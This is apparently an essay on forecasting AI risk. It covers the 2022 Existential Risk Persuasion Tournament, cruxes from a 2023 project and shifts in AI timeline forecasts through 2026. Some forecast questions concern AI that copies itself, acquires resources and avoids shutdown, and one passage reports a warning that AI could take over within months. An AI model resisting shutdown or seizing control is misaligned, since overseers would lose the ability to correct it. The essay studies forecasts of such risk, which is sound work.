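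This supports the finding that people disagree more about the future of AI than about its present, although the survey was about work and the economy, not existential risk. The last row of the table complicates this finding because it concerns what people say AI already does for them. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median result for American growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. Beliefs about time saved contributed most to this gap. An apparent disagreement about the future may therefore start with different experiences of AI today.

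Anthropic's staff have unusual experience with AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Staff also have a financial interest in AI's success, and people who expected little from AI would have been less likely to join the company. Researchers could separate some of these explanations by giving staff and other workers the same tasks and AI tools, then timing them. If both groups saved the same amount of time, the difference in their answers would probably come from the work they do or the tools they have. The public's expectations might then rise as those tools spread.

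## Do views change when component questions are answered?

If a question about AI is a crux for someone, learning the answer should change their estimate of the risk. The sceptical and concerned forecasters in the 2023 project wrote down in advance what they would think after each possible answer, so researchers can compare those predictions with the forecasters' later views. One of the questions now appears to have an answer, and many people's forecasts of AI progress have changed a great deal since 2023. It is much less clear whether estimates of the risk of catastrophe have changed too, because researchers have rarely asked the same people for them twice.

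### What a fair test needs

Yael, the concerned participant, put the risk of existential catastrophe at 22.9%. Yael expected to raise that estimate to 30.5% if evaluators found by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and to lower it to 19.4% if they didn't. Asking Yael again just before and just after such a finding would test this prediction. If the estimate stayed near 23%, Yael would have been wrong about how persuasive the finding would be.

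The effect of a "no" is harder to test because a "no" arrives gradually. Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance over about seven and a half years. Suppose the finding was equally likely to come in any month, and nobody had reported it by the halfway point. Yael should then give it about a 19% chance in the time remaining and put the overall risk at 21.5%, down 1.4 percentage points in nearly four years. Such a small, slow fall would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary changes of mind.

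Vague wording can also spoil the test. One of the 2023 questions asks whether AI will have "autonomously and intentionally changed or heavily influenced" the result of a democratic election. Two people could agree about everything an AI did during a campaign and still disagree about whether it heavily influenced the result. Another question requires AI to write five published review articles and five of Apple's top-ten apps with no human help, but outsiders usually can't tell how much of an app a person wrote. For the question about evaluators, the testing organisation sets its own standard for what counts as effective, and if several organisations disagree, a panel decides.

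A group's median can also move because different people are answering. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) avoids this problem by following named individuals.

Finally, other events can change people's views at the same time. Three of the concerned participants lowered their estimates in spring 2023 because governments were paying more attention to AI, although none of the project's questions was about to close. Researchers could account for this by also following people who had said that a particular answer would not change their estimates. If those people's estimates changed just as much when the answer came, something other than the answer probably caused the change.

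### The 2022 tournament

The project's sceptics came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

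The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a wider category of catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and pandemics, but the difference was greatest for AI.

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

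| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The median expert had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035.

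Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The same rapid progress drove all four outcomes, so they aren't independent. If they were, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the experts' view of near-term AI progress by about 65 to 1. The olympiad result alone would justify odds of slightly less than 4 to 1.

Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts had also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, but their forecasts there were less accurate. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $3.50 from experts and $4.50 from superforecasters. General optimism about technology would explain both results without any special insight into AI. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming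 that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

The institute then checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. Accuracy on these questions is therefore no reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%, or the reverse. The questions ranged from carbon capture to bioweapons, so accuracy on the AI questions alone might be more relevant. But someone could predict AI's test scores perfectly and still be wrong about whether people will be able to control AI.

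More of the tournament's questions close in 2030. On one of them, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%.

### Where the 2023 questions stand

The table shows six of the questions from the 2023 project. Each pair of chances gives the concerned group's median first and the sceptics' second. The next two columns give each group's median risk of existential catastrophe if the answer is yes, then if it is no. The figures in a row may come from different people.

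| Event by 2030 | Chance | Concerned: yes, no | Sceptics: yes, no | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 10%, 20% | 20%, 24% | 0.12%, 0.10% | Solution announced in September 2026 |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25%, 10% | 25%, 25% | 0.10%, 0.10% | Open; little effect from AI so far |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33%, 19% | 26%, 21% | 0.20%, 0.10% | Open; human professionals ahead |
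| Countries enforce a pause in AI development for six months | 5%, 3% | 9%, 22% | 0.09%, 0.10% | Open; researchers still calling for a pause |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32% | 0.10%, 0.10% | Open; one of the five publicly alarmed |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 17% | 1.0%, 0.02% | Open until a survey in 2030 |

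The question about mathematics covers the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the one about the equations for how fluids flow. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that hardly anyone had expected this so soon. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected it in about 2054. Todd, a writer who is more bullish about AI than most, had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

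Yet this answer shouldn't have much effect on anyone's estimate of catastrophe, if the 2023 participants correctly predicted how their own estimates would change. The sceptics had thought a solution twice as likely as the concerned group had, but it would have raised the median sceptic's estimate only to 0.12%. The concerned group's median was slightly lower with a solution than without one. So this result is a poor test of whether resolving a crux changes people's minds, but it could be a useful control. If the 22 participants gave much higher estimates today, AI's success in mathematics would probably not be the reason.

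Todd notes that most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on output and employment by now, and they were right. Forecasters have therefore been wrong mainly about what AI can do, not about how quickly it changes the economy. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that new abilities take a long time to spread, but many people who expect a later acceleration would also predict a few years of slow adoption.

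Humans still have the advantage in forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that professionals beat AI systems in four consecutive quarterly contests, by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals were also ahead of every individual system on a more recent leaderboard. Several papers have claimed that AI matches superforecasters, but their tests used events that had already happened, so information about the outcomes may have leaked in.

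The question about alignment researchers was the project's strongest divergent crux, and recent news makes a "no" more likely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, one of the five researchers, said in November 2026 that AI could potentially take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. His statement isn't an estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100, so it doesn't show how far his own probability has moved. But if he doesn't halve his estimate, three of the other four researchers must halve theirs for the answer to be yes. A "no" would make the concerned group more worried and wouldn't change the sceptics' views.

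### Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and 2026

Some forecasters have changed their views most in response to evidence that the 2023 list of questions didn't cover. In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The closest question from 2023 was whether an AI would write and release better AI-writing software without anyone asking it to, but AI can speed up research enormously without doing that.

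The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, had published forecasts throughout the year, so we can see how much this estimate mattered. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

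After METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that AI would replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every mental task before 2028.

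The Forecasting Research Institute's much larger expert panel had changed its views less, but it last answered about six months before METR's estimate appeared. In April and May 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040. They used a scale that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The same people answered both times, so the change isn't due to turnover. But 74% of them stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

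The panel also forecast when AGI would arrive, assuming it arrives this century. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute staff defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The panel's median dates are two decades later than the AI Futures Project's, but the panel had not answered this question before, so they don't show whether its timelines have shortened.

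Many of the panel's shorter-range forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Todd forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts. AI reached 94% by September.

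Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts also underestimated it, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He attributes some of his own errors to being unsure in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last. He also misread benchmark scores. Moving from 2% to 4% may take as much progress as moving from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects the next gain to be another two points will be much too cautious.

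Individual forecasters haven't all moved steadily in one direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that people mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in early 2026. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. People with consistent beliefs can't predict which way their forecasts will move next, so a long run of changes in one direction would suggest that forecasters were reacting too slowly to new evidence. These reversals could mean that forecasters overreact to the latest models, or just that the evidence was mixed.

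### Have estimates of catastrophe moved?

A higher level on the panel's scale means AI matters more, for good or ill, so none of these changes is a change in the probability of catastrophe. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

Repeated estimates of the risk itself by the same people are much rarer. The 2023 project collected them twice, eight weeks apart. The sceptics' median barely changed, while the concerned group's fell by five points. Eight weeks was too short for many component questions to be answered.

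The AI Impacts surveys cover a longer period. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those from 2016 and 2022, which makes the answers easier to compare. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the equivalent forecast for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Yet the median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in both years.

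This is some evidence that timelines can shorten without making a group more worried, but it isn't strong. AI Impacts surveyed different samples in the two years, and 5% may be little more than a default answer. The median can also stay the same while many answers above and below it change. In 2023, for instance, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording.

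The institute could fill much of this gap by adding a question about extinction to its panel and repeating it every year. It could also go back to people who have already made conditional forecasts. In a pilot, METR (2025) and the institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect for society if AI sped up AI research. The 18 participants disagreed considerably about what such a result would mean. Now that METR has estimated a real acceleration, asking them again would show whether their views changed as they had predicted.

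### Why an earlier date might not change the risk

Someone can have good reasons to change their timeline and keep the same estimate of catastrophe. The 2023 sceptics already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at most mental work by 2100, so learning that this will happen in 2030 instead of 2060 can raise their estimate by at most 10 percentage points. The earlier date could still matter because it leaves less time for safety research, but a person who thinks AI will be easy to control will give little weight to this.

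An earlier date matters more to people who think catastrophe is possible but a long way off. James, a sceptic, said his view would be "substantially different" if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because it would take time to build very advanced AI, more time for it to become misaligned, and still longer for it to kill everyone.

The project's survey of longer-term outcomes gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. The median sceptic put the chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI at 7.6% before 2100 and 12% in the following century. If someone with those estimates came to expect everything to happen a hundred years sooner, their estimate for this century would rise to 19.6%. The median concerned participant gave 35% and 3%, so the same change would raise their estimate only to 38%. Shorter timelines should therefore bring these two people closer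 together, provided the sceptic thinks AI will be just as dangerous if it arrives sooner.

But evidence of faster AI research may not justify moving up the whole timeline. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research but denies that it shows how quickly AI that excels at AI research will become better than experts at everything else. People with long timelines often expect a delay between these two milestones, because AI would need to collect data in fields where experiments are slow or success is hard to measure. METR's report didn't address that delay, so it gives them no reason to abandon their view. The report was a crux for the AI Futures Project, which treats the two milestones as parts of the same process.

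### Learning from other people's changes of mind

The 2023 participants expected to learn a lot from whether people like themselves became more or less worried, which makes later changes in their views harder to interpret. If superforecasters are mostly waiting for other superforecasters to change their minds, they may all keep their current views even after seeing evidence that would otherwise persuade them. Unchanged views also don't prove that they are stubborn, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect much chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%.

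The opposite problem arose in November 2026, when Mowshowitz collected forecasts that the AI Futures Project, Christiano, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others had changed in response to METR's report. A reader who treated each change as a separate reason for concern would count the same report several times. Before updating on a colleague's new forecast, it helps to ask what evidence they have that you don't.

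The two groups in 2023 also had different expectations about how much the sceptics would learn. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the value of each question to the sceptics using the concerned group's probabilities for the events. For the question about AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown, the median value was about 120 times higher than with the sceptics' own probabilities. Most of that difference arises because the median concerned participant gave the finding a 25% chance and the median sceptic gave it 1%. If evaluators report it by 2030, the event will have surprised the sceptics, and their next estimates will show whether they also move as far as they said they would, from 0.1% to about 1%.
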